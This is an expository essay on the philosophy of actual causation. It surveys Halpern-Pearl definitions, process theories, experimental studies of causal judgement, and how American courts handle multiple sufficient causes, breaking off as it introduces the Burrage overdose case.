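The earlier versions count some things as causes that few people would accept. In an example from Jonathan Livengood, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and his 17 supporters count as causes of his victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the two people who voted for the loser become causes of the winner's victory too. Had eight of the winner's supporters voted for the third candidate, the result would have been 9 to 2 to 8. One of the loser's supporters could then have produced a 9 to 9 tie by also switching to the third candidate.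 The 2015 version rules out this argument because it only allows the other votes to be held fixed as they were actually cast.

Every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, and anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the two earlier ones. The 2015 version is also easier to compute with. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) use it in an algorithm that finds every cause of an event in a model, though they call the 2015 version one of several proposals. They show that the algorithm is practical for models of up to 15 variables. In the bottle example, it finds two causes, Suzy's throw and the impact of her rock.

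### The merged fires under each version

Halpern and Pearl's example has two arsonists in a dry forest, and the same reasoning applies to the farmhouse. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we test fire A by removing fire B. The house then burns if fire A burns and stands if it does not, so fire A is a cause. Fire B is a cause by the same argument, so both versions match what most people say.

Under the 2015 version, we may hold fire B fixed only at its actual value, burning. The house then burns with or without fire A, so fire A is not a cause, and neither is fire B, for the same reason. If we remove both fires, the house stands, so the pair is the cause, as collectivists hold. Halpern calls each fire part of a cause.

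Halpern sees some advantage in the 2015 definition, which counts each fire as a cause by itself when the fires are small and both are needed to destroy the house, but only as part of a cause when either is enough. The earlier versions count each fire as a cause in both cases, which is what Swanson disliked about individualism. Halpern also suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense, so someone who calls fire A a cause need not be mistaken.

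That suggestion fails when one agent controls another. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader and his henchman shoot an enemy at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. If the leader had not shot, neither man would have fired, so the leader's shot passes the but-for test and is a cause by itself. This means the pair of shots is not minimal, so the henchman's shot is not part of any cause, although his bullet was as lethal as the leader's.

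### How much depends on the model

Halpern describes a way to make each fire count as a cause again without changing the 2015 definition. We add three variables for how the house burned: fire A alone, fire B alone, or both together. The house burns if any of the three is "yes". In fact both fires burned, so "fire A alone" and "fire B alone" are "no". If we hold those two values fixed and remove fire A, "both together" becomes "no" and the house stands, so fire A is a cause. The same test makes fire B a cause.

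He regards this as a merit. Someone who includes the three variables evidently cares how the fire happened, and without fire A it would have happened differently. This is similar to defending the but-for test by describing the effect in more detail, except that here the extra detail is in the model.

But a modeller can also add just one of these variables, so that the house burns if fire A burns or if fire B burns without fire A. Then fire A is a cause, and fire B is not part of one. Halpern accepts this too, on the ground that someone who uses such a model is interested only in whether fire A was responsible. The verdict on fire B therefore changes from "part of a cause" to "no part of a cause" with the choice of variable, although nothing about the fires has changed.

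Hall's boulder example is sensitive in the same way. Suppose the model records only whether the boulder falls, whether the hiker ducks and whether he walks on. The fall is not a cause of his walking on, because he walks on without it whether or not we hold his ducking fixed. The result changes if we add a variable for whether the boulder rolls towards him. If we hold that variable at "yes" and remove the fall, he has no reason to duck, the boulder hits him, and he does not walk on. The fall now counts as a cause of his walking on, although the added variable describes a real stage of the story.

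Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that an event can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. They think the choice of model is the right thing to argue about, because lawyers and others who disagree about causes are often disagreeing about which description of the situation is better. This is true of many disputes, but their definition gives no answer when two accurate models lead to opposite conclusions.

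### The antidote and the unpoisoned coffee

A more serious difficulty arises even without a change of variables. An assassin means to poison a man's coffee, but has a change of heart and leaves the poison out. A bodyguard, knowing nothing of this, puts an antidote in the coffee that would have neutralised the poison. The man drinks the coffee and survives. Hardly anyone would say that the antidote saved him. The equation is

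Survives = antidote or no poison,

and both conditions on the right-hand side were met. This is the equation for the two fires with the same values. Any definition that uses only equations and values must therefore give the antidote the same status as fire A. People who call fire A a cause of the burning and deny that the antidote caused the survival cannot be using such a definition.

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote is a cause, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version, it is not a cause, because we may not imagine poison that was not there when testing the antidote. But the antidote and the lack of poison together are a cause, so the antidote is part of a cause, just as fire A is. If people call each fire a cause because it is part of one, we need to explain why they don't call the antidote a cause too. Halpern finds the result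 not so unreasonable, but concedes that intuitions may differ.

His other reply adds information about what is normal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations, and combined them with a theory of defaults. In a later version, developed with Hitchcock, the imagined situation that reveals the dependence must be at least as normal as what actually happened. To show that survival depended on the antidote, we must imagine a poisoned cup without an antidote, which is not at least as normal as the actual cup. To show that the house's destruction depended on the fires, we imagine a field with no fire in it, which is more normal than what happened. The fires therefore still count as causes, but the antidote does not.

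The drawback of a normality condition is that it makes what caused what depend on what is usual or proper. Experiments find that norms affect people's causal judgements, but that does not settle whether norms affect causation itself. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer think they do not, and argue that definitions with a normality condition face both old counterexamples and new ones.

Another of Halpern's cases shows how hard it is to apply normality consistently. An engineer flips a switch, a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The flip does not seem to be a cause of the train's arrival. But if the model has a variable for each track, we can hold fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track and imagine that she left the switch alone. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern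 rejects this result because a train that fails to take the track set for it is less normal than what happened.

By that standard, Suzy's throw may not count as a cause. To show that she broke the bottle, we have to imagine that Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and does not hit it, which also seems less normal than what happened. A defender could reply that rocks often miss, whereas trains seldom vanish from the rails. But then whether Suzy broke the bottle would depend on how often Billy misses, and in the usual story his aim is perfect.

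Blanchard and Schaffer prefer to blame the model. As Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, report, they propose a model of the coffee with the same structure as early preemption. One way to build it is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

Neutralises = antidote and poison

Survives = no poison or neutralises

The antidote did not actually neutralise any poison. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine poison in the cup, the man dies, so the lack of poison is by itself a cause of his survival. The lack of poison and the antidote together are therefore no longer a minimal cause, and the antidote, like the second assassin who stood ready but had nothing to do, no longer counts as a cause.

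This works, and it needs no theory of what is normal. But the added variable has the same form as the one that kept the second arsonist from counting as a cause. "Neutralises" is "yes" when there is an antidote and "no poison" is false. "Fire B without fire A" is "yes" when there is a fire B and "fire A" is false. Nothing in the equations explains why the extra variable improves the model of the coffee but spoils the model of the fires. A plausible explanation is that the antidote could help only by neutralising poison, a chemical event that did not take place, whereas fire B did everything that a fire does to a house. Andreas and Günther say there is still no general account of which models are appropriate.

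### Removing information instead of events

Andreas and Günther's own analysis starts by removing information from the model until it no longer determines whether the effect occurred, rather than by imagining that the cause was absent. They keep all the equations, then add the candidate cause. If the equations now guarantee the effect, and still do whichever actual facts we put back in by intervention, the candidate produced it.

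For the farmhouse, the test would leave out the facts that fire A and fire B burned. The equation alone doesn't settle whether the house burns, and adding fire A guarantees that it does. For the bottle, the test would keep only the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Adding Suzy's throw then guarantees that the bottle shatters, but adding Billy's throw does not, because his throw could have shattered the bottle only if his rock had hit it.

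Andreas and Günther's analysis also handles the cases of the engineer and the boulder. In the simplest model of the tracks, the train arrives whichever way the switch points, so removing information never leaves its arrival undetermined, and the flip is not a cause. For more detailed models of the switch, they need a further condition, that the absence of the candidate cause would not also have produced the effect. They argue that definitions like Halpern's must hold facts fixed to handle the cases of Suzy and the assassins, but that doing so makes the flip and the boulder count as causes.

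Their analysis also fails on the antidote case, as they acknowledge, because that case has the same equations and values as the two fires. They suspect that it leaves out a needed distinction between events and absences. The fires are both events, whereas the lack of poison is an absence. In later papers they turned to a condition about which facts are deviant, meaning abnormal or contrary to a norm.

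Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, examines the seven definitions that the two philosophers published between 2020 and 2025, some as theories of regularity and others as theories of difference-making. They contrast both kinds with counterfactual theories. He proves that their latest definition, which removes information about both cause and effect, gives the same verdicts as one of their regularity theories and as a counterfactual definition.

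Suppose that some facts, together with the cause, guarantee the effect. If the same facts also guarantee the effect when the cause is absent, they guarantee it alone. Conversely, if they guarantee it alone, they guarantee it when the cause is absent. So asking whether the facts leave the effect open, without specifying whether the cause occurred, is the same as asking whether the effect could fail if the cause were absent and the facts still held.

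Beckers also objects that the two philosophers have changed their minds about examples. They used to say that preemption and switches differ in structure, and now say that they differ in what is deviant. He tests the newer view with two cases. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while her supervisor stands by to shoot if she loses her nerve. The victim reaches hospital alive, and a trainee surgeon saves him while her supervisor stands by to operate if she cannot. The two cases have the same structure, and most people would presumably say that each trainee brought about the outcome. Under the later definitions, the assassin's shot is a cause but the surgeon's operation is not, because her supervisor's readiness to step in violates no norm.

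He concludes that verdicts cannot serve as fixed data for testing theories if their own defenders revise them. This is a good reason to distrust verdicts on the finer variations of the railway switch case, but a weaker reason to distrust the verdict on Suzy, which nobody in this dispute has withdrawn.

### Causes without causal models

Halpern and Pass try to state the definition without relying on causal models. A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C had still been true, B would have been false. The definition also includes a minimality condition. In Suzy's case, C is the statement that Billy's rock did not hit. The definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, and it gives the same verdicts as the 2015 version when the statements are simple conjunctions about the variables of a causal model.

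The new form covers claims that the old one could not express, such as claims about the effects of someone's beliefs. It also allows "fire A or fire B" as a cause, which Halpern and Pearl had excluded. This cause passes the but-for test, which each fire alone fails, because the house would have stood if neither fire had burned. Mackie and Swanson had already favoured treating "fire A or fire B" as the cause.

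The choice of C needs strict limits, however. On the day of the fire the farmer sneezed and the house burned, so it is true that he sneezed if and only if the house burned. If C could be that statement, then with C held fixed the house would not have burned without the sneeze, and the sneeze would count as a cause. Halpern and Pass make their definition relative to a language, which determines what C may say. What counts as a cause therefore depends partly on the choice of language, as it did before on the choice of variables. They also allow theories of counterfactuals that permit backtracking, because people do reason that way about causes. Anyone who uses such a theory needs another way to avoid concluding that the barometer caused the storm.

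### Three concepts in place of one

All these proposals assume there is a single relation to define. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, argues that there are at least three, and that the rival definitions describe different ones. He reasons that people want to know the causes of an outcome partly to prevent similar outcomes, and that the three kinds of cause call for different preventive measures.

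| Kind of cause | Test | Example | How to prevent the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The outcome would not have occurred without it | A lone assassin's shot | Stop the shot |
| Path-changing | The outcome depends on it when we hold other facts at their actual values | The shot of an assassin with a partner in reserve | Stop the shot, then stop the partner, who will now act |
| Contributing | The outcome depends on it when we may also change other facts, within the limits of the 2005 version | One of two merged fires | Stop both fires |

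Every total cause is also path-changing, and every path-changing cause is also contributing. Fischer warns that removing a merely path-changing cause can be dangerous, because the backup may be invisible until the cause is gone. For example, if a fuse that keeps blowing seems to be stopping someone from making toast, removing it might lead to a short circuit and a fire.

The distinction helps with the Major and the Sergeant. If a model lets each officer order an advance, order a retreat or stay silent, the Major's order is a total cause, because the soldiers would have retreated had he told them to. The Sergeant's order is only a contributing cause, because it affects what the soldiers do only if the Major is silent. Fischer can therefore agree with people who say that both orders were causes and still explain why the Major's seems more important. Schaffer and Lewis will still disagree, because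 they deny that the Sergeant's order was a cause at all. Likewise, the gang leader is a total cause and his henchman a contributing one.

Fischer also uses prevention to argue against treating a pair of fires as the cause. A person who learns that the pair caused the damage has not learned whether stopping one fire would have prevented it. The same problem arises when eight members of an eleven-member committee oppose a policy. Each of the eight is a contributing cause of its defeat, and a supporter who wants to reverse the result has to persuade at least three of them.

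This is a sound argument for keeping the three tests apart, but the same reasoning makes the antidote a contributing cause. An enemy who wanted the man dead would have to remove the antidote as well as add the poison, just as someone who wanted to save the house would have to stop both fires. Fischer suggests that a model should include only serious possibilities, which would exclude remote ones such as a rescue by someone who was nowhere near. But poison is presumably a serious possibility for a bodyguard who carries an antidote. A simpler reason to deny that the antidote saved the man is that it had no poison to act on.

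## Causes as producers of their effects

The antidote had no poison to act on, and Billy's rock had no bottle left to hit. We can state both facts without imagining a different course of events. Process theories of causation build on such facts. They hold that a cause brings about its effect through a connecting process, such as a rock's flight or a fire's spread through grass, regardless of what would have happened without the cause. Philosophers call this relation production.

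### Passing something on

The philosopher of science Phil Dowe set out the best-known process theory at length in 2000. It relies on conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total stays the same in any isolated system. For Dowe, a causal process is the history of an object that carries a conserved quantity. A causal interaction occurs when two such histories meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity. A flying rock carries momentum and passes some of it to the glass. The rock's shadow can move along a wall just as fast, but it carries no momentum and can't break anything.

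This account easily handles overdetermination and late preemption. Both fires deliver heat to the farmhouse, so both are causes, even though either would have been enough. Billy's rock flies through empty air and delivers nothing, so only Suzy's throw is a cause. The account also handles the wall with a narrow gap, where removing one fire would not change how the farmhouse burns, because each fire supplies some of the flame that comes through.

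Taken literally, the conserved-quantity account counts too many things as causes. Sunlight gives the bottle energy, and Billy's rock exchanges a little momentum with it through gravity. A defender can say that neither contributed to the breaking, but then has to explain what contributing means, and the obvious answer is making a difference. The account is also little help with a committee vote, since the energy of the raised hands is not what passes the motion.

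### Hall's argument for two concepts

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argues that production is only one of two things we mean by causation. He starts from five claims that he thinks are true.

- Transitivity: if *c* caused *d* and *d* caused *e*, then *c* caused *e*.
- Locality: a chain of causes with no gaps in space or time connects every cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: the process itself and the laws of nature settle whether it is causal, whatever is going on around it.
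- Dependence: if *e* would not have occurred without a distinct event *c*, then *c* caused *e*.
- Omissions: a failure of something to happen can be a cause or an effect.

Counterfactual theorists accept the fourth claim, and Hall thinks they also need the first three to deal with preemption. Lewis's causal chains rely on transitivity, and his quasi-dependence relies on intrinsicness. Locality would distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

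The problem arises in cases of double prevention. In Hall's main example, an escort pilot protects a bomber by shooting down an enemy fighter. The bombing depended on the escort's shot, so by Dependence the shot caused it. Hall shows that this conclusion conflicts with each of the first three claims.

Locality fails first, because the dogfight takes place hundreds of miles from the bomber and has no effect on it. To count as a cause, the escort's shot would have to act across a gap in space and time. Someone might fill the gap with absences, such as the enemy's failures to approach, aim and fire. Hall replies that if these absences are anywhere, they are where the enemy would have met the bomber. That place need not be on the route actually flown, since the bomber might have swerved when attacked.

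Intrinsicness fails because the bombing depends on the escort only if the enemy's base was going to order an attack, as Lewis had conceded. Adding the base's plans to the process that led to the bombing might save intrinsicness, but it would make the enemy's intention to attack the bomber one of the causes of its success, which Hall calls ridiculous.

Transitivity fails much as it did for the hiker and the boulder. If causation were transitive, the alarm clock that woke the enemy pilot would count as a cause of the bombing, because without it he would not have been in the air for the escort to shoot down. In another case, Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips over a root and arrives too late. The breakage depended on the trip, and the trip depended on his running, so his attempt to stop her would count as a cause of the breakage.

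Omissions lead to the same three conflicts. Hall concludes that the five claims can all be true only if they describe two relations. Production is transitive, local and intrinsic to the process. Dependence is the relation that the but-for test detects, and it can involve omissions. The two usually occur together, so we seldom notice the difference. The merged fires and Suzy's throw are cases of production without dependence. The escort's shot and Bennett's April rain, which kept the forest standing until June, are cases of dependence without production.

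Anyone who rejects one of the five claims can avoid this conclusion. Lewis gave up the idea that causation is always intrinsic, and theories based on causal models do not require transitivity. Hall concedes that his argument does not show that the claims must divide into exactly these two groups, and he calls the division a working hypothesis. He is less worried by the objection that one concept would be simpler than two. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, "mother" can refer to the woman who supplied the genes, the one who carried the child or the one who raised it, and we overlook the differences because they are usually the same person.

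His better argument for the division is that the two relations have different uses. Suppose a poor player wants only for her team to win, and the team is sure to win without her. She should stay on the bench, although she can help produce a victory only by playing, because her decision should be guided by what the win depends on. But someone who asks what led up to the broken window wants to hear about Suzy's rock. Billy's trip is a good answer only to a narrower question, such as why the window broke even though Billy set out to save it.

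### Production without physics

Hall defines production in terms of sufficient sets, as the NESS test does, rather than energy or momentum. For any moment before the effect, we look for a set of events, none of them superfluous, that would have been enough to bring it about if nothing else had been happening then. If there is only one such set at every moment leading up to the effect, and the sets fit together when we trace them back, their members produced it.

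When a backup or a second fire creates more than one such set, Hall uses a simpler situation as a blueprint, much as quasi-dependence does. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a producer, and the two fires again count only if a fairly loose match is enough. The escort's shot never counts, because if nothing else had been happening at that moment, there would have been no enemy and the bomber's own flight would have been enough for the bombing.

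A case suggested by the philosopher Stephen Yablo favours production over Lewis's theory of influence. Billy has a Smart Rock, with sensors, a computer and its own propulsion. If Suzy's throw had gone even slightly differently, the Smart Rock would have shattered the bottle at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way. Her rock broke the bottle, even though neither her throw nor any point in the rock's flight makes any difference to the shattering.

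Trumping is harder for Hall's definition. The processes started by the Major's order and the Sergeant's both seem to run to completion, so the definition makes the Sergeant a producer too, just as quasi-dependence made him a cause. No process connects Merlin's spell in the morning to its effect at midnight, and Hall restricts his definition to worlds where causes do not act across gaps in time, so it does not apply to that case.

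### Causing something by removing an obstacle

Double prevention is more common than the story of the bomber suggests. Schaffer points out that in many guns, the trigger only moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the firing pin. The finger removes something that was preventing the shot, and does not push the bullet even indirectly. If double prevention is never production, the woman who shot the dictator did not produce his death.

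Hall discusses a similar case, a device that fires only when it receives two signals. Inside the device, one signal works by blocking a part that would have stopped the other. Hall thinks it can be correct to say that both signals produce the firing, if we treat the device as a unit, or that only the other signal does, if we describe the device's parts. Applied to the gun, this lets us say that the woman killed the dictator, but whether she produced his death then depends on how much detail we use to describe the gun. That weakens the appeal of production, which seemed to depend only on what happened.

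Omissions pose the same difficulty more directly. A gardener who fails to water the plants passes nothing to them, yet most people would say that the neglect killed them. Dowe calls such cases "quasi-causation" and explains them with counterfactuals. Hall also treats them as pure dependence, so he has to decide which absences count as causes. His typing, for example, also depended on no meteorite hitting his house.

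Dividing causation into production and dependence solves the problem of redundant causes for rocks and fires, but not for causes that work by removing an obstacle. Suppose a second escort would have shot down the enemy if the first had missed. The bombing no longer depends on the first escort's shot, and the shot still did not produce it, but we are inclined to give the first escort some credit. If we replace the second escort with a shield that makes the bomber invulnerable, the inclination mostly disappears. Hall lists this as an unsolved problem and tentatively suggests holding fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire, which is how causal models deal with Suzy and Billy.

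### What people attend to

Hall polled people informally and found that they disagree about the escort pilot. Psychologists have studied such judgements more systematically, with results that at first seem to conflict.

Clare Walsh and Steven Sloman reported six experiments in 2011 that compared causes linked to their effects by a continuous mechanism with causes that made a difference without one. People preferred to use the word "cause" when there was a mechanism. But they accepted "prevent" both when something interrupted a mechanism and when the outcome changed without one, so preventing an event is not simply causing its absence.

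*A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Chang (2009) whose results favour dependence over production. A toy train knocks down a house of cards. In some versions a person pushes the train, and in others the train is already moving and the person opens a gate that would have stopped it. Sometimes a second train would have knocked the cards down anyway. Causal ratings were higher when the collapse depended on the person's action, and it made no difference whether the person pushed the train or opened the gate.

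Gerstenberg and colleagues used short films of colliding balls so that people could see for themselves what would have happened otherwise. In a preliminary study, ball A hit ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. One group of 41 people judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A, and another 41 judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome. Across 18 films, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

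That result alone did not rule out process theories, because the films also differed in what actually happened. A first main experiment, with 82 people, therefore included pairs of films in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In one film of one pair, a brick would have blocked B if A had not knocked B off course, and in the other film the brick was out of the way. People said that A caused B to go through the gate in the first film but mostly denied it in the second. A theory that considers only the actual motion of the balls must predict the same judgement for both.

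A process theorist could reply that A produced B's path in both films, but that the question was whether B got through the gate. The results give this reply a little support. People who rated causes before being asked about counterfactuals gave A somewhat more credit in three films where B would have gone through anyway. But people also considered counterfactuals without being asked about them. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they judged similar films. People looked along the path B would have taken, although the instructions for causal judgements had not mentioned that path.

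### Two balls that might both be causes

The second main experiment used 32 films, each with three balls, two of them possible causes of the outcome. One group of 80 people judged what would have happened without one of the balls. Another 41 rated how responsible each ball was for the outcome, from 0 to 100. A replication that asked about causing instead of responsibility gave very similar results. The table shows the films that match the philosophers' cases.

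| Film | Ball | Did the outcome depend on it? | Did it pass on force? | Mean rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | Each ball | Yes | Yes | 76 and 75 | 66 |
| Either ball enough | Each ball | No | Yes | 76 and 76 | 68 |
| Preemption | The ball that struck first | No | Yes | 92 | 75 |
| Preemption | The backup | No | No | 4 | 11 |
| Chain of collisions | The first ball | Yes | Yes | 79 | 87 |
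| Chain of collisions | The second ball | No | Yes | 59 | 46 |
| Double prevention | The ball that knocked a blocker away | Yes | No | 39 | 34 |

People rated the overdetermining balls as highly as balls that were both needed, so the puzzle of the two fires also arises for simple collisions. The preempting ball got the highest rating in the table, although it fails the but-for test. The double preventer passes that test but got barely half the rating of the overdetermining balls. These results seem to support the production account, but in the chain the first ball got more credit than the second, although both passed on force. Only the first was necessary.

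The predictions come from the team's counterfactual simulation model. It assumes that people run a rough simulation of the physical scene in their heads, with some random error, and use it to test what would have happened. A ball first has to have made some difference, however slight, to when or where the outcome occurred. The model then scores the ball on further tests:

- Whether: would the outcome have failed to occur if we had removed this ball?
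- How: would the outcome have occurred at a slightly different time or place if we had nudged this ball's starting position?
- Sufficient: would this ball have made the difference if the other candidate had not been there?

Fully passing these three tests adds about 29, 25 and 32 points respectively to a ball's rating. With the first test alone, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.61. Adding the second test raised this to 0.82, and adding the third raised it to 0.87. A rival model that used only what visibly happened, such as contact, speed and transfer of force, reached 0.77. A fourth test, of how robust the link was, gave nearly the same scores as the first in these films, so the team left it out.

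Gerstenberg and colleagues conclude that people have a single counterfactual way of thinking about causes, with several aspects, so Hall's two concepts are unnecessary. The evidence that people use both kinds of information is strong, but the evidence that they have a single way of thinking is weaker. In these films, the "how" test gives the same answers as asking whether a ball passed on force to the target, so the ratings can't show whether people imagine nudging the ball or just notice the collisions.

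The model also underrates the preempting ball, because it lowers the ball's rating for a backup that people seem to ignore. Yablo's Smart Rock would be a worse problem, because removing Suzy's throw would change nothing about the shattering, so the model would not count the throw as a cause at all. The team acknowledges the same weakness for trumping and suggests removing several causes at once, but the Sergeant's order would then presumably count as a cause too.

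The double preventer's average rating was 39, but participants disagreed about it, with some rating that ball close to zero and others rating it highly. When the team sorted people by how they weighed the tests, the smaller group, about 15 of the 41, cared mainly about how the outcome came about. The larger group gave more weight to whether the outcome would have happened without the ball and to whether the ball was sufficient for it. But nearly everyone rated the preempting ball close to the maximum. So the balance between process and dependence varies with both the person and the case.

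### Double prevention on purpose and by accident

Intention may affect how much weight people give to physical connection and to dependence. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) used cases of double prevention and late preemption to separate the two. People judged causes mainly by dependence when they understood events in terms of goals or functions, and by both dependence and physical connection when they understood events mechanically. This would explain why we readily credit an escort pilot with helping to cause the bombing if he shoots down an enemy to protect the bomber, but hesitate if his gun went off by accident.

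*Revisiting causal pluralism* (2024) summarises earlier research as showing that people give a high causal rating to someone who directly brings about an outcome, whether or not they meant to, but give one to a double preventer only if the act was intentional. One interpretation is that intention makes people look for dependence instead of a process. Two preregistered experiments, with 400 and 450 participants, gave evidence against this. Intention raised the ratings of both the direct actor and the double preventer, and participants seemed to understand the double preventer's link to the outcome as a process. If so, the ordinary idea of a process is broader than Dowe's or Hall's, and may include removing an obstacle.

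Accidents give clear evidence that people need more than dependence to call something a cause. In a story that Paul Henne and Kevin O'Neill used in 2022, Mike accidentally knocks a bottle of beer, and Jack is about to catch it when Peter accidentally bumps into him. The beer would not have spilled without Mike's knock or without Peter's bump, yet people tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not. Hall could say that only Mike produced it. Henne and O'Neill argue that a counterfactual theory can explain the same judgements, because people think differently about the alternative without the knock and the alternative without the bump.

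## What courts do when several causes were each enough

A participant in an experiment can give a cause 39 points out of 100, but a court has to decide whether a defendant is guilty or liable. Judges normally settle cause in fact first, using the but-for test, and then turn to proximate cause, which can only remove causes from the list. For example, if a railway carelessly delays a train and a flood hits it much later and much further down the line, the damage would not have happened without the delay. Courts still do not hold the railway liable, because the train met the flood by coincidence. Proximate cause cannot help the owner of the farmhouse, because both fires have already failed the but-for test. To make the fire-setters pay, a court has to depart from that test.

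### The pattern of rulings

Courts depart from the but-for test more often than their definitions of cause suggest. Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, collected both the definitions and the decisions of courts in the English-speaking tradition. The table gives his findings for harmful acts, with examples to illustrate them.

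| Causes | Example | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Two small fires that can cross the ditch only together | Both fire-setters |
| Either enough, both set by wrongdoers | Two large fires | Both fire-setters |
| Either enough, one of them natural | A large fire and a fire from lightning | The fire-setter, almost always |
| Any two of three enough | Three discharges, any two of which would kill the fish | All three polluters |
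| One enough, the other too small | A mortal chest wound and a cut on the arm | The attacker who stabbed the chest; courts disagree about the other |
| Preemption | One fire burns the house down before another arrives | Only the person who set the earlier fire |

Liability in these cases is generally full, so the owner can collect the whole loss from either fire-setter.

Preemption can still affect the amount of damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (New Hampshire, 1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's bare wire to save himself and died of the shock. The court reasoned that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company owed nothing for his lost future, only for any suffering the shock had caused. The court used the counterfactual only to set damages, not to decide what had killed him.

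In other cases, timing decides who counts as a cause. Moore reports a rule that a cause must make its effect happen sooner. The Delaware Supreme Court applied it in *Oxendine v. State* (1987), where a father beat his young son a day after the father's girlfriend had injured the boy. The medical witnesses could not say that the beating had hastened the boy's death, so the court set aside the father's manslaughter conviction. Bennett showed that this amendment to the but-for test is contradictory as a theory of events, though it has served judges well enough in practice.

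Courts treat failures to act differently from acts. Suppose a garage forgets to repair a car's brakes, and the driver, unaware of this, never presses the pedal and hits someone. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the harm on its own. When each of two failures was enough for the harm, courts mostly hold neither person liable. Moore finds the same tendency in cases of double prevention, as when two people each stop a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer. The but-for test also gives this result, and courts accept that result here although they reject it for fires.

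### The merged-fire cases

The best-known American cases concern fires started by locomotives. In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1898), a railway's fire had joined another fire for which nobody was known to be responsible. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the railway did not have to pay.

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to follow that ruling. A fire that began in a bog in August 1918 smouldered until October, when high winds drove it towards the plaintiff's land. Other fires were burning in the area, and the railway argued that one of them might have destroyed the property anyway. The trial judge told the jurors to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if it had mingled with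 fires the railway had not set. The jury found for the plaintiff, and the Supreme Court approved the instruction.

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire north-east of the plaintiff's timber, and a second fire, of unknown origin, came from the north-west. The fires met about 940 feet from the timber and destroyed it, though either would have done so alone. The Wisconsin court held the railway liable for the whole loss. It reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could escape liability by blaming the other, the innocent owner would bear the loss.

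The judges kept the distinction behind the *Cook* decision. They would have excused a railway whose fire had joined one started by lightning, or a fire large enough to absorb the railway's. But they required the railway to prove that either had happened, and it could not.

The old distinction between natural fires and fires that were somebody's fault can reasonably be defended as a rule about compensation. If lightning would have burned the timber anyway, making the railway pay leaves the owner better off than if the railway had been careful. If the other fire was somebody's fault, the owner would have had a claim against that person, and the railway's fire should not destroy that claim. But the origin of the other fire does not change what the railway's fire did to the timber, and most courts have since dropped the distinction for harmful acts.

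### "Substantial factor" and section 27

The words "material or substantial" in the Anderson instruction resemble "substantial factor", a phrase the legal scholar Jeremiah Smith had proposed in 1911. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, adopted Smith's phrase in the first *Restatement of Torts* (1934), its summary of American injury law, and kept it in the second (1965). Under both, an act is a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in causing it. When two forces are each sufficient to cause the harm, a jury may find that the defendant's force was a substantial factor even though the harm would have happened without it.

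Moore calls the substantial factor test circular and vague. "Bringing about" harm means causing it, so a juror who doesn't know whether fire A caused the damage can't find out by asking whether it was a substantial factor in bringing the damage about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he adds that the test avoids trouble with overdetermination mainly because it is too vague to give wrong answers. Any but-for cause automatically counts as substantial, so lawyers use the but-for test where it works and otherwise rely on their own causal judgement.

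That is a less serious problem in a courtroom than in a theory. Jurors who agree that both fires burned the timber need an instruction that lets them say so, and this one does. But when they disagree, for example about a small fire that joined a very large one, the word "substantial" leaves them to decide how much is enough without a standard.

The third Restatement, whose volume on physical harm appeared in 2010, returned to the but-for test and added a separate rule for multiple sufficient causes. Under section 27, if several acts occurred and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each "is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". The rule applies whether or not the competing cause was somebody's fault, so a railway that starts a fire can no longer deny causing the damage on the ground that a fire started by lightning would have done the same.

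The official commentary extends the rule to cases where no single act was enough. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road. No one of them could push it over alone, but any two could, and the commentary counts all three as causes. This is the reasoning of the NESS test, and the case has the same structure as the committee vote. A different section excuses people whose contribution to such a group was trivial, on the ground that the harm is outside the scope of their liability.

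The wording of section 27 does not separate overdetermination from every kind of preemption. Suppose the poison in Wright and Puppe's example would have killed the woman at the moment she was beheaded. The poisoning alone would then have caused her death at the same time, as the section requires. The commentary therefore has to exclude preempted causes separately, and lawyers still need to know which cause was the backup before they can apply the rule.

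### A death from several drugs

Criminal courts face the problem most often in overdose cases. Under a federal statute, anyone who unlawfully supplies certain drugs must serve at least twenty years if "death or serious bodily injury results from the use" of the drug. Scalia (2014) wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Burrage v. United States*, which addressed what "results from" requires.

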